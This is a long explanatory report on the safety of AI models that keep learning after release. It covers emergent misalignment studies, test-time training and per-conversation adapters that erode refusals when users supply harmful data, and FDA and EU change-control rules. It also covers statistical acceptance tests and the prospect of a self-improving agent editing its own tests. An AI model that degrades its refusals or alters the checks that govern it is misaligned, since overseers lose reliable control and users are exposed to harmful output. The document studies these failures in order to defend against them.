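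*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the lengths matched, further training could switch the same model back and forth between misaligned and aligned. This weakens the claim that emergent misalignment is a stable change inside the model. It is not very reassuring for a system that keeps training, though, because a superficial feature of each new batch could make its behaviour better or worse.

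The experiments also used more extreme data than an ordinary product would, since every coding answer in the main dataset was flawed. Cursor's training may reward some code with undetected security holes, but it also rewards a lot of sound code. Betley and colleagues cite work in which learning to exploit a reward also led to emergent misalignment, so Cursor's reward failures are a reason to test for it, though not evidence that it happened.

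### Updates during a single conversation

Test-time training makes much smaller updates and often resets the weights after each answer. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested whether these limits are enough to keep a model refusing harmful requests. In their simplest experiment, a model received a harmful request, trained only on the text of that request for up to ten steps, answered it and then returned to its original weights.

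The test used ten sampled answers to each of 50 requests, and a request counted as a failure if at least one answer was harmful. With adapters, the average failure rate across models rose from 4 to 17 per cent. A reset can't prevent this, because the harmful answer comes before the reset.

The two largest models hardly changed. Qwen3-32B never rose above its original 2 per cent, and Llama-3-70B went from 4 to at most 8 per cent, although Antonelli and colleagues had not tuned the training for either model. The results for smaller models were also uneven. When all its weights were trained, Gemma 7B went from 10 to 18 per cent after one step but dropped to 6 per cent after two. Each request counts for 2 percentage points, so those differences come from only a few requests. The average is good evidence that training on the prompt can weaken refusals, but not that it usually does.

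Failure rates rose much further when an outsider could also supply harmful training examples, and the two large models were then vulnerable too. If a system learns from its inputs, whoever supplies them has some control over how it changes. Earlier research similarly found that including harmful prompts in the questions used for TTRL, the majority-vote method, could amplify a model's harmful behaviour.

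Some systems would keep their updates for a whole conversation. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a chat service that trains an adapter on each user message and discards the adapter when the conversation ends. (This is a different group from the one behind In-Place TTT.) They ran 100 conversations of 12 messages, each ending in a harmful request, on four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, once with updates and once without. Both runs used the same user messages, so the difference between them measures the effect of the updates.

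Updating the weights raised the models' compliance with the final requests by an average of 13 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 15 to 31 per cent, and Qwen3-8B's from 59 to 72. Qwen3-8B was already failing in most of these conversations with its weights frozen, so the updates worsened an existing weakness.

Feng and colleagues then let the models answer the same messages but trained them on other text. Most of the increase disappeared, even when the replacement text was a harmless message on the same topic or a harmful one on a different topic. In this setting, eleven updates on harmless text did little damage. This is consistent with the approximation at the start of the section, in which an update changes an answer only to the extent that it points in the relevant direction.

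The result also suggests a defence. A service can answer a message without training on it, so it can be strict about which messages it trains on. An existing safety filter flagged all the hostile conversations before the final request. Antonelli and colleagues had proposed a different check, which measures whether an update makes the model better at predicting a private collection of harmful text. It worked against their basic attacks, but it missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B in Feng and colleagues' tests.

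In this chat service, a user who corrupts the adapter affects only their own conversation, unlike someone who manipulates a model trained on everyone's data.

### Protecting refusals during training

Developers can also change the training itself. One approach limits how far the model may move, by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = new-task loss + β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the updated model's output probabilities differ from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This method penalises changes in behaviour, whereas Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy for forgetting penalised changes to the weights. It protects only behaviour the developer measures, so the prompts used to calculate KL need to include some that the model should refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work that used a KL penalty to teach a model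 a narrow task without making it broadly misaligned.

A fixed penalty also slows down harmless learning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, propose a penalty that adapts. Their system repeatedly estimates how risky the model's behaviour is during training, either with a judge or from the model's internal activity before it answers, and restricts updates more tightly when the risk rises. They report that models of 3 to 8 billion weights stayed safe on both harmless and hostile data and performed competitively on the task. They conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is not fundamental but comes from training methods that don't adapt. That is plausible for the cases they tested, but the method depends on the risk estimate detecting the problem, and a detector of refusal failures could miss emergent misalignment.

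Another approach is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety. The experiment in which 3 per cent of the weights proved critical makes this attractive, because the other 97 per cent could still learn. But the experiment showed only that changing the critical weights is enough to destroy safety behaviour. Freezing them may not be enough to preserve it, because later layers can still change how the network uses what the frozen weights compute.

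Developers can also leave out the training examples that most damage alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) considers a model that learns a series of tasks and must keep its loss of alignment below a set limit. Measuring that loss directly takes a lot of computation because it requires testing the model's safety after many small shifts in its weights. The method instead filters examples by the gradient each one produces.

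Its experiments also showed that after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the examples with high gradient scores, small further changes to its weights were enough to make its safety collapse. This is a problem for any system that updates repeatedly, because a model in that condition might pass a refusal test and then fail it after the next minor update, even if the new data were harmless.

Training models to be safer before release hasn't solved the problem either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to give models better values from the start by changing their pretraining text. Some of the models behaved considerably better, but all four became misaligned after training on each of three narrow harmful datasets, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

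A reset stops damage from building up more dependably than any of these methods, because it doesn't require anyone to know what went wrong. But it also erases whatever the model learned, so a model meant to learn permanently can't reset after every task. It needs a way to keep the new skill while removing the side effects.

### From small open models to products

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion weights, because researchers can retrain them cheaply and inspect them freely. Results from small models don't consistently overstate or understate the risks in large ones. The largest models resisted simple test-time training, but the largest models Schreiber and Goldstein tested were the most prone to emergent misalignment.

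Many of the updates were also stronger than a cautious operator would choose. In Feng and colleagues' chat service, for instance, the settings multiply the adapter's contribution by 64 before adding it to the model's output. Weaker settings might reduce the harm, but would probably also reduce the benefit. Commercial services often have separate filters for requests and answers, which could catch some of the failures counted here.

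Some of the reported failure rates may be too high. Most of the studies use an AI judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and Antonelli and colleagues found that standard judges could overstate the failure rate by up to 13 points, because a model trained too hard on one prompt may produce garbled text that looks like compliance. Their study corrected for this, but others may not have.

The largest gap in the evidence is over long periods of use. Among the systems here that train themselves, Absolute Zero had the longest run with regular safety tests, at 200 steps, and it trained on its own coding problems. At four or five releases a day, Cursor would pass 200 releases in six or seven weeks, and each release would use far more data than an Absolute Zero step, with a reward based on real customers. The refusal tests described here also leave out fast-weight layers. Those layers reset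 for each input, so damage shouldn't accumulate between users, but the adapter experiments don't show whether a very long document could weaken a refusal before the reset.

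## Legal rules for products that change after approval

Medical regulators have dealt with a narrower version of this problem for years. A hospital device may use a neural network to read X-rays or heart signals, and retraining the network can make the device better or worse at the job it was tested for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union both allow such retraining, but they require the manufacturer to commit in advance to the change and to the test it must pass.

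The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to apply again, which is reasonable for a redesigned pump but burdensome for software that could improve every month.

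### Locked and adaptive algorithms

FDA suggested another approach in April 2019, in its discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. According to JD Supra, the paper distinguished devices whose algorithms are "locked" when FDA authorises them from devices that continue to learn, so their outputs may change. Researchers often call the second kind adaptive. Until then, FDA had authorised only locked algorithms, which manufacturers retested after each update, according to Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019).

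A locked algorithm can still change many times, as long as people make the changes between releases. A model whose fast weights reset for every input would probably also count as locked, because the same input always produces the same output. A device is harder to regulate when its future behaviour depends on data that nobody has collected yet.

FDA allows some changes after approval through a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer submits along with the device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. FDA published detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and replaced it in August 2025 with a new edition that describes the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI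 for Medical Devices*, note that the new edition also explains which changes still need a new application.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance that the changed device should reach. FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For example, "reduce false alarms by retraining on more data from the same sensors" could qualify, but "improve the model" would be too vague.

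The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It has four components:

- **Data:** how the manufacturer will collect and label new cases, and how it will keep the test cases away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the software may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
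- **Evaluation:** what the manufacturer will measure, which statistical tests it will use and what result counts as a pass.
- **Release:** how the update will reach users, what they will be told and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards.

The protocol should also state that if a change fails its evaluation and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer can repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

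The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Changes that are harmless separately may cause problems when combined. For example, one update might make a device more sensitive to faint signals, and another might let it accept images from a noisier scanner.

FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because a comparison with the most recent version alone could miss a slow decline. Ten updates that each lowered accuracy by half a percentage point would leave the device five points less accurate than the one FDA reviewed. Manufacturers that plan to reuse their test cases should explain how they will keep developers from learning too much about them, because repeated testing on the same cases makes a version more likely to pass by chance.

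### What a plan can and cannot change

By law, changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also generally expects them to stay within the device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for), because it is hard to judge in advance whether a device will be safe for a new purpose. Within those limits, a plan can cover retraining to improve performance, new input sources such as another brand of scanner, and some improvements for a particular group of the original patients.

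FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices. Each had an authorised plan.

| Software | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion analysis | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using heat-camera images, or giving results directly to patients |
| Feeding tube X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes, and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
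| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Cancer imaging | Finding lesions faster without falling below set accuracy levels | Use on patients outside the original population |

The collapsed-lung detector needs a new application because the plan didn't cover collapsed lungs. Its accuracy, which matches the feeding-tube software's, doesn't matter at that stage.

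The limit is stricter in the ventilator example. The plan included the retraining, but the manufacturer could not use the reference standard it had promised (the method for deciding the correct answer for each patient), so it used another. The new method might have been just as good, but FDA had agreed to the retraining only together with a particular test.

Revising the plan generally requires a new application too. Without that rule, a manufacturer with a disappointing result could lower the pass mark and release the update. Because the manufacturer must fix the test first, it also can't look at several results afterwards and report the most flattering one.

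### A patient monitor from plan to release

FDA discusses an example of alarm software for intensive care. The software reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. Staff may start to ignore alarms if too many are false, so the manufacturer wants to retrain the model to produce fewer false alarms.

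The plan requires the false alarm rate to fall by a statistically significant amount. It also requires that the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, fall no more than an agreed margin below the original device's. Without the second requirement, the software could reduce false alarms simply by sounding fewer alarms of every kind, which would be dangerous.

FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 3 points. The manufacturer then has to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new version detects more than 87 per cent. If it detects 895 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, its measured sensitivity is 89.5 per cent, and the confidence interval runs from about 87.6 to 91.4. The whole interval is above 87, so the update passes. If it detects 179 of 200, the measured sensitivity is the same,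 but the interval runs from about 85.3 to 93.7 and the update fails. (This treats the original's 90 per cent as exact. Uncertainty about that figure would make the test harder to pass.)

When an update meets both conditions, the manufacturer revises the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the new version without another FDA review.

In a second version of the example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, but it can also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer needs a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. An early warning might save lives, or it might lead doctors to treat patients who would have stayed well, and a test of whether the software detects existing instability can't show which.

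This manufacturer noticed the new ability, but the tests in its plan measured only detection. A less attentive company could have released the same model without knowing what else it could do. Yudkowsky's point about cars and planes applies even to software this narrow.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

A plan has to state whether people will carry out each update or software will install it automatically, and how often updates are expected, from once a year or less to continuously. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, but regards them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go and discuss them with FDA before submitting an application.

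Automatic updates must still pass a test before release, so the test has to be automatic too. It must use cases the software can't train on, and a failed test has to block the update. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, and how it will confirm that critical functions such as alarms still work after an update.

Some updates apply to every copy of a device, while others adapt it to one hospital or one patient. For the second kind, the plan must explain which local conditions justify a different version, and the labelling must describe the version each user has. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its software for patients with a particular condition and installs the update only at the relevant hospitals.

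Local versions may suit each hospital's patients better, but they are harder to test. A small hospital may see only 200 relevant emergencies in several years, which in the example above was too few to show that an update was safe enough. The manufacturer could combine data from many hospitals, but the combined result might hide a problem at one of them.

### How many devices use a plan

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, although published counts differ. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168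 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, adds a third count, listing 22 radiology devices with plans that FDA cleared in 2025. Adding those to the 28 from 2024 gives 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Poor records may explain part of the disagreement. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices in the preprint, FDA's database did not match the device's public summary, and the researchers had to resolve the mismatch by hand. Even by the highest count, most AI devices have no plan.

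At least one company has used its plan to release a retrained model, a new version of Fibresolve. This software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). It also had to perform at least as well as the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

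Fibresolve remains a locked device that receives planned releases. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring adaptive medical AI, manufacturers generally lock AI devices after authorisation and validate any later change. No device on the American market is publicly known to update its own weights continuously, though this rests on a general description of the market and an exception may exist. Although FDA has been willing to consider continuous learning for years, its experience is therefore almost entirely with ordinary retraining.

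Oversight after release is also weaker than the plans might suggest. The public summaries examined in the radiology preprint did not mention continuous monitoring or specify how much performance drift would lead the manufacturer to retrain a device, though some manufacturers may have set such limits in confidential documents. *AEGIS* adds that FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because manufacturers don't have to report one. A plan protects patients well against a bad update, but much less well against a decline caused by changes in the patients the model is used on.

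### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a similar rule for high-risk AI, a category that includes some medical devices and software for screening job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

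Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act therefore allows a system to keep learning after it is sold, as long as the changes stay within limits the provider set in advance.

The Act doesn't specify how precise those limits have to be, so a provider might try to describe a range of changes broad enough to cover almost anything. The FDA's guidance is much more detailed on this point. Medical devices also fall under a separate EU regulation with its own concept of a significant change, which doesn't exactly match the Act's.

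*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that the cost of repeated assessments currently often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The reform would add predetermined plans to the device regulation too. The paper warns that these plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that foreseeing changes is often impossible for the most innovative products.

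The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect the data it later learns from. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires its provider to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and to deal with any loops that remain.

The intensive-care alarm shows how such a loop could start. Suppose the software correctly detects that a patient is becoming unstable, a nurse responds, and the patient recovers. The alarm now looks false because the record shows no emergency after it. A model retrained on such records to reduce false alarms would learn not to raise alarms for patients whose emergencies it had helped prevent. If the test cases came from the same records, the faulty model would pass. A plan therefore has to specify how people will decide which alarms were false, as FDA's emphasis on the reference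 standard implies.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The exception for planned changes has therefore not been tested in practice.

### When nobody can list the changes

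According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, but apparently none based on generative AI. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three ways such a device may change: its manufacturer may update or retrain it, the model may continue to evolve, or another company may alter the underlying model.

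Updates made by a supplier are a new problem. The maker of a hospital assistant may build it on a language model that another company trains and updates. The maker can't write a plan for changes it doesn't control, but it can reduce the problem by choosing a supplier that keeps the weights behind each model name fixed, as Anthropic does. FDA is considering responses that range from having the manufacturer document a change to requiring authorisation beforehand, with predetermined plans as one option. The agency's discussion paper is not guidance, and some of its ideas for oversight after release may require new legal powers, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

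A larger difficulty is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do differently after an update. The alarm software has one job and can fail mainly by missing an emergency or raising a false alarm. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began giving dangerous advice about marriage. That model would have passed under a plan that named the coding change and tested only coding skill.

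FDA partly addresses this problem in its guidance by asking manufacturers to check specifications that an update might affect unintentionally. A developer could apply this to refusals, honesty and respect for a user's limits, and set a pass mark for each before training. These checks would have caught the loss of refusals in Shao and colleagues' self-trained coding models. They would still miss any failure the developer had not thought to measure, and a general-purpose model has many more such failures.

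The discussion paper proposes a different way to evaluate generative devices before they are sold. FDA describes it as an assessment of competency, loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. Examiners test a doctor on a broad sample of cases and infer that the doctor can handle the rest. This suits a general-purpose model better than a list of specifications, but the comparison is less helpful for updates. A licensed doctor keeps learning for decades without requalifying after each lesson, but a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, while a bad update could reach every hospital that uses the model on the same day. The inference is also weaker for a model that has just been retrained, because retraining may have harmed its performance in an area that the sample didn't cover.

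The rule about intended use carries over best to narrow products. The plan for Cursor's Tab could be fairly short. It might permit updates that reduce unwanted suggestions, provided that users accept a higher share of suggestions, the total number accepted doesn't fall, and accepted code contains no more security flaws than the original model's. Composer would be much harder to confine this way, because its intended use, "writing software", is so broad that a model could become much more powerful without going beyond it.

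Timing is another obstacle, because these rules assume that the manufacturer has time to test a change before it is used. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves little time for this, and Acikgoz and colleagues' method leaves none because the model answers as soon as it has trained. A regulator could authorise the update procedure and limit how far each update can move the weights, but no one would test the particular model that answered a given request.

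## What an acceptance test can guarantee over many updates

The FDA's change control plans and Cursor's release cycle both require an updated model to pass an acceptance test before release. One test can give good evidence about one update, but a system that updates every few hours needs more than a thousand tests a year, and errors that hardly matter in a single test can add up.

### Losses too small to see

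A product that releases an update every five hours makes 1,752 releases a year. If each release lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points and the developer compares it only with the previous version, the product loses 17.5 points in a year, although no single comparison shows a noticeable decline.

An ordinary test could not have detected the loss in any one release. On 490 problems, the number in Fan and colleagues' final evaluation, the score of a model that is right 60 per cent of the time has a standard error of

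√(0.6 × 0.4 / 490) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3.1 points, more than 300 times the loss of 0.01 points. Each version would have to answer about 190 million problems before that loss equalled two standard errors.

A paired test like Fan and colleagues' reduces this noise, because only the problems on which the two versions disagree affect the result. If they disagree on 4 per cent of the 490 problems, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points. This is a large improvement, but the test is still far too coarse to detect the loss in one release.

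A fixed reference version helps because losses accumulate against it until the test can detect them. If the developer compares every release with the original, and the two disagree on 10 per cent of problems, the standard error is 1.4 points. The accumulated loss reaches twice that after about 290 releases, or two months.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this kind of decline, which they called "bio-creep", in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be shown to be no worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. A series of drugs can pass such tests while each is slightly worse than the last. For software, an update is acceptable if it stays within the margin on every measure and improves at least one. With a margin of 1 point, ten updates could each detect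 slightly more disease but correctly clear fewer healthy patients, and the share of healthy patients cleared could fall by almost 10 points in total.

Comparing only with the original has a different weakness, because a version that has gained 10 points could lose 9 of them and still beat the original. Feng and colleagues therefore designed rules that test a candidate against previously approved versions and limit the rate of bad approvals. In their simulations, bio-creep was common under simpler rules, while the stricter ones controlled it without blocking many useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same. If it changes, the developer has to rerun the reference version on current cases, because its old score no longer applies.

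### Repeated testing

A test that passes a useless update 5 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of passing at least one out of 14 useless updates. If all 1,752 releases in a year were useless, it would pass about 88 of them.

Reusing the same problems makes the test even less reliable. Suppose a developer tries 100 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current version and keeps the one with the highest score. With a standard error of 0.9 points, the winner will typically look about 2.3 points better because it happens to suit those problems. Testing it on fresh problems would show that the gain was not real. If each round starts from the previous winner, the system gradually adapts to the test problems even though nobody trains it on them.

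Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose a procedure that deals with both problems. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. They replace the proof with statistical evidence. The system can search for candidates in any way it likes, but it must then freeze the one it chooses and compare it with the current version on newly drawn problems. Before it sees the results, it reserves part of a total error budget, δ. One way to divide the budget gives the kth test an error rate of

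αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These rates never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. If δ is 5 per cent, the first test has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing an update that does not improve the score. The limit is about 0.045 per cent for the tenth test and less than two in a hundred million for the 1,752nd. So the chance of accepting any such update over the system's whole life is at most 5 per cent.

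This rule guards against the slow decline because it requires evidence that an update is better, while the earlier comparison required only that it not be found worse. But the rule also blocks many small improvements. According to a formula in the paper, about 236,000 fresh problems are enough for a 90 per cent chance of confirming a gain of 1 point on the first test. By the 1,752nd test, this rises to about 660,000. A gain of 0.1 points needs a hundred times as many. More efficient tests may need fewer problems, but confirming small gains will still take a lot of them.

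Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes to the settings of a numerical program. A quick check that adopted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the runs. They also tried their own procedure on a model trained on the image dataset ImageNet-100, where it accepted one update and rejected the next. Two decisions can show that the procedure runs, but not that its error rate holds over thousands of updates.

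The guarantee also depends on whether the developer tests one frozen checkpoint or the training procedure that produced it. A checkpoint's results don't extend to the procedure, and tests of the procedure measure its average result, not the result of every model it produces. A method like TT-SI, which trains a new adapter for each uncertain request, could pass with a good average even if some of its adapters did harm.

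### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Testers often watch results as they arrive and stop when they have seen enough. This is a mistake with an ordinary test, because someone who keeps adding problems until the test passes the update at the 5 per cent level will eventually get a pass, even if the update makes no difference.

An anytime-valid test avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. For each paired problem, let X be 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each problem by

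1 + λX

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the new version is no better than the old, the money doesn't grow on average, and a result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With λ at 0.5, each win multiplies the money by 1.5 and each loss halves it. For a 5 per cent error rate it has to reach 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. The tester can look after every problem, because the limit applies to the whole sequence at once.

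In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built tests of this kind into SEA, a coding agent that changes its own instructions and tools. Each round produces a certificate that records the decision, the measurements behind it and the error budget spent. To judge a proposed edit, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower limit for the gain in average reward, and subtracts an allowance for how far the edit shifts the results. The edit passes if the remainder is above a threshold, which the operator can set slightly below zero. A negative threshold could let through edits that make the agent a little worse, so bio-creep would again be possible.

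SEA's experiments provide no direct evidence about weight updates because the base model's weights stayed fixed in every reported run. SEA's "adapter" was a set of probabilities for choosing among short written instructions, such as one to make the smallest possible change to the code. Sengupta designed a way to train a LoRA adapter on successful attempts but did not run it.

The test for edits also had little effect on the results. On 52 programming tasks with GPT-5.5 as the base model, SEA solved 29 with its algorithms off and 34 with most of them on. The edit test was off in the second run because one round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest combined. In a separate run with only the edit test on, SEA solved 36, its best result, but the test accepted no edits, so this was in effect the same configuration that had scored 29. Sengupta recognises the 36 as lucky and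 notes that every figure comes from a single run. With that much variation, the gain from 29 to 34 could also be chance.

The proofs behind SEA's statistical tools assume that the data do not depend on the system that learns from them, but a self-improving agent helps generate its own data. For example, an agent's practice could drift toward the kinds of task that suit its latest change, and the test would then overstate how useful the change is on other tasks. Sengupta conjectures, but does not prove, that the guarantees still hold when the tools are combined in such a loop.

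### The capacity theorem

More testing can't always make up for a system that keeps enlarging the range of models it could become. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025, first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) proves a result about this in terms of capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of models can fit under every possible labelling.

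Suppose a model divides a line at one point and labels the two sides. It can label two points in any way, but with three points it can't give the middle one a different label from both its neighbours, so this kind of model has a capacity of 2. A curve of degree d can change sign d times, so its capacity is d + 1. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has will eventually be able to fit anything, including noise. The change that looks best to the agent can therefore make it worse at learning patterns that hold for new data, which is the tension in the original title.

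According to the theorem, a finite number of examples is enough to get close to the best reachable model, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all models the system could reach has limited capacity. Limiting each step separately isn't enough, because even though any single fixed model has a capacity of zero, the set of all possible models can fit any labels.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from a source that never changes, that the test data are independent of the training data, and that the loss is bounded. It also covers one kind of self-modification at a time. A product like Composer violates the first assumption, because its users' reactions depend on what the current version does. Wang and colleagues say that such data would need different mathematical tools.

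They propose an acceptance rule with two parts. The new model must belong to a family whose capacity the developer limited in advance, and its measured error must satisfy

new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the most that any model's measured error is likely to differ from its true error, and τ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting. The rule doubles ε because the measured error may be up to ε too high for the old model and up to ε too low for the new one. If ε is 1 point and τ is 0.5, the measured error must fall by at least 2.5 points.

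Each accepted update then lowers the true error by at least τ, with high probability, so the system must eventually stop accepting updates. If the error starts at 40 per cent and the best reachable model has an error of 10 per cent, a τ of 0.5 percentage points allows at most 60 updates. At one accepted update every five hours, the system would reach that limit in less than two weeks.

Under this rule, developers can reuse one test set if they fix the family of models and the thresholds before looking at the test set. This works because ε covers every model in the family at once, including any that scores well on the test set by luck. But ε is roughly √(capacity / number of test examples), so the guarantee is almost useless for large neural networks.

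A network of fixed size already satisfies the theorem's condition. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a finite number of possible settings, so its capacity can't exceed 16 billion. Ordinary weight updates only move it from one setting to another. But if the capacity were near that limit, an ε of 1 point would require about 160 trillion test examples. Even the 131,072-weight adapter from the first section could need about 21 billion. These are worst-case figures, and Wang and colleagues accept that large fixed networks often do well on new data despite such bounds.

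The theorem is therefore more useful for agents that can keep adding code, memory or larger models. A limit on capacity also would not enforce the capability-ceiling reading of the ban, because a network of fixed size can learn to find security flaws without any change in its capacity.

This rule and Wu and colleagues' procedure both depend on the system being unable to change the test. An agent with full access to a computer, like Irregular's, might be able to edit the test as well as the model. Wang and colleagues suggest making the test permanent, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring every change to it to pass another test. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the last test in that series.

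### What the test measures

A rigorous statistical test can't make up for a poor measure. A certificate based on TTRL's majority vote could establish, with any desired confidence, that a model's answers agree with each other more often than before, but those answers might still be wrong more often.

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide or check an improvement from most to least reliable. Some of the systems described earlier provide examples.

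| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Covers only what people can state formally |
| Execution feedback | The running time of TTT-Discover's chip programs | Misses faults that the test cases don't trigger |
| Learned judge | The AI judge in Shao and colleagues' safety tests | Makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit |
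| Self-assessment | TTRL's majority vote | Can reward confident mistakes |

Developers use the signals near the bottom, despite their weaknesses, because they apply to more tasks. For example, no proof checker can tell whether medical advice is good. Chen and colleagues saw a pattern across the literature linking stronger signals to stronger improvement, but they did not measure the relationship.

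In one experiment, models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, each round changed the answers less, and the amount of new information fell by 55 per cent. A single outside check in the third round made the answers change more again. SEA uses a mixture of signals. Its agent writes tests from a bug report and keeps only those that fail on the faulty program. Running the tests gives better evidence than the agent's opinion of its own repair, but the agent may have misunderstood the bug, so a wrong repair can still pass.

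A strong signal doesn't guarantee a good result either. In another study the survey covers, a coding model's success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward was based on correct checks of its programs. An acceptance test on new problems would catch that failure because the measured skill declines, but it would miss a system that keeps improving on a goal that is no longer the right one. Chen and colleagues, whose ranking takes the goal as given, call this frame lock-in.

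### Abilities and conduct outside the test

The main objection to relying on acceptance tests is that a test of task performance does not limit the model's conduct or the abilities that the test leaves out. Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the score that the developer declares in advance, so it would not cover misconduct like that of the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code.

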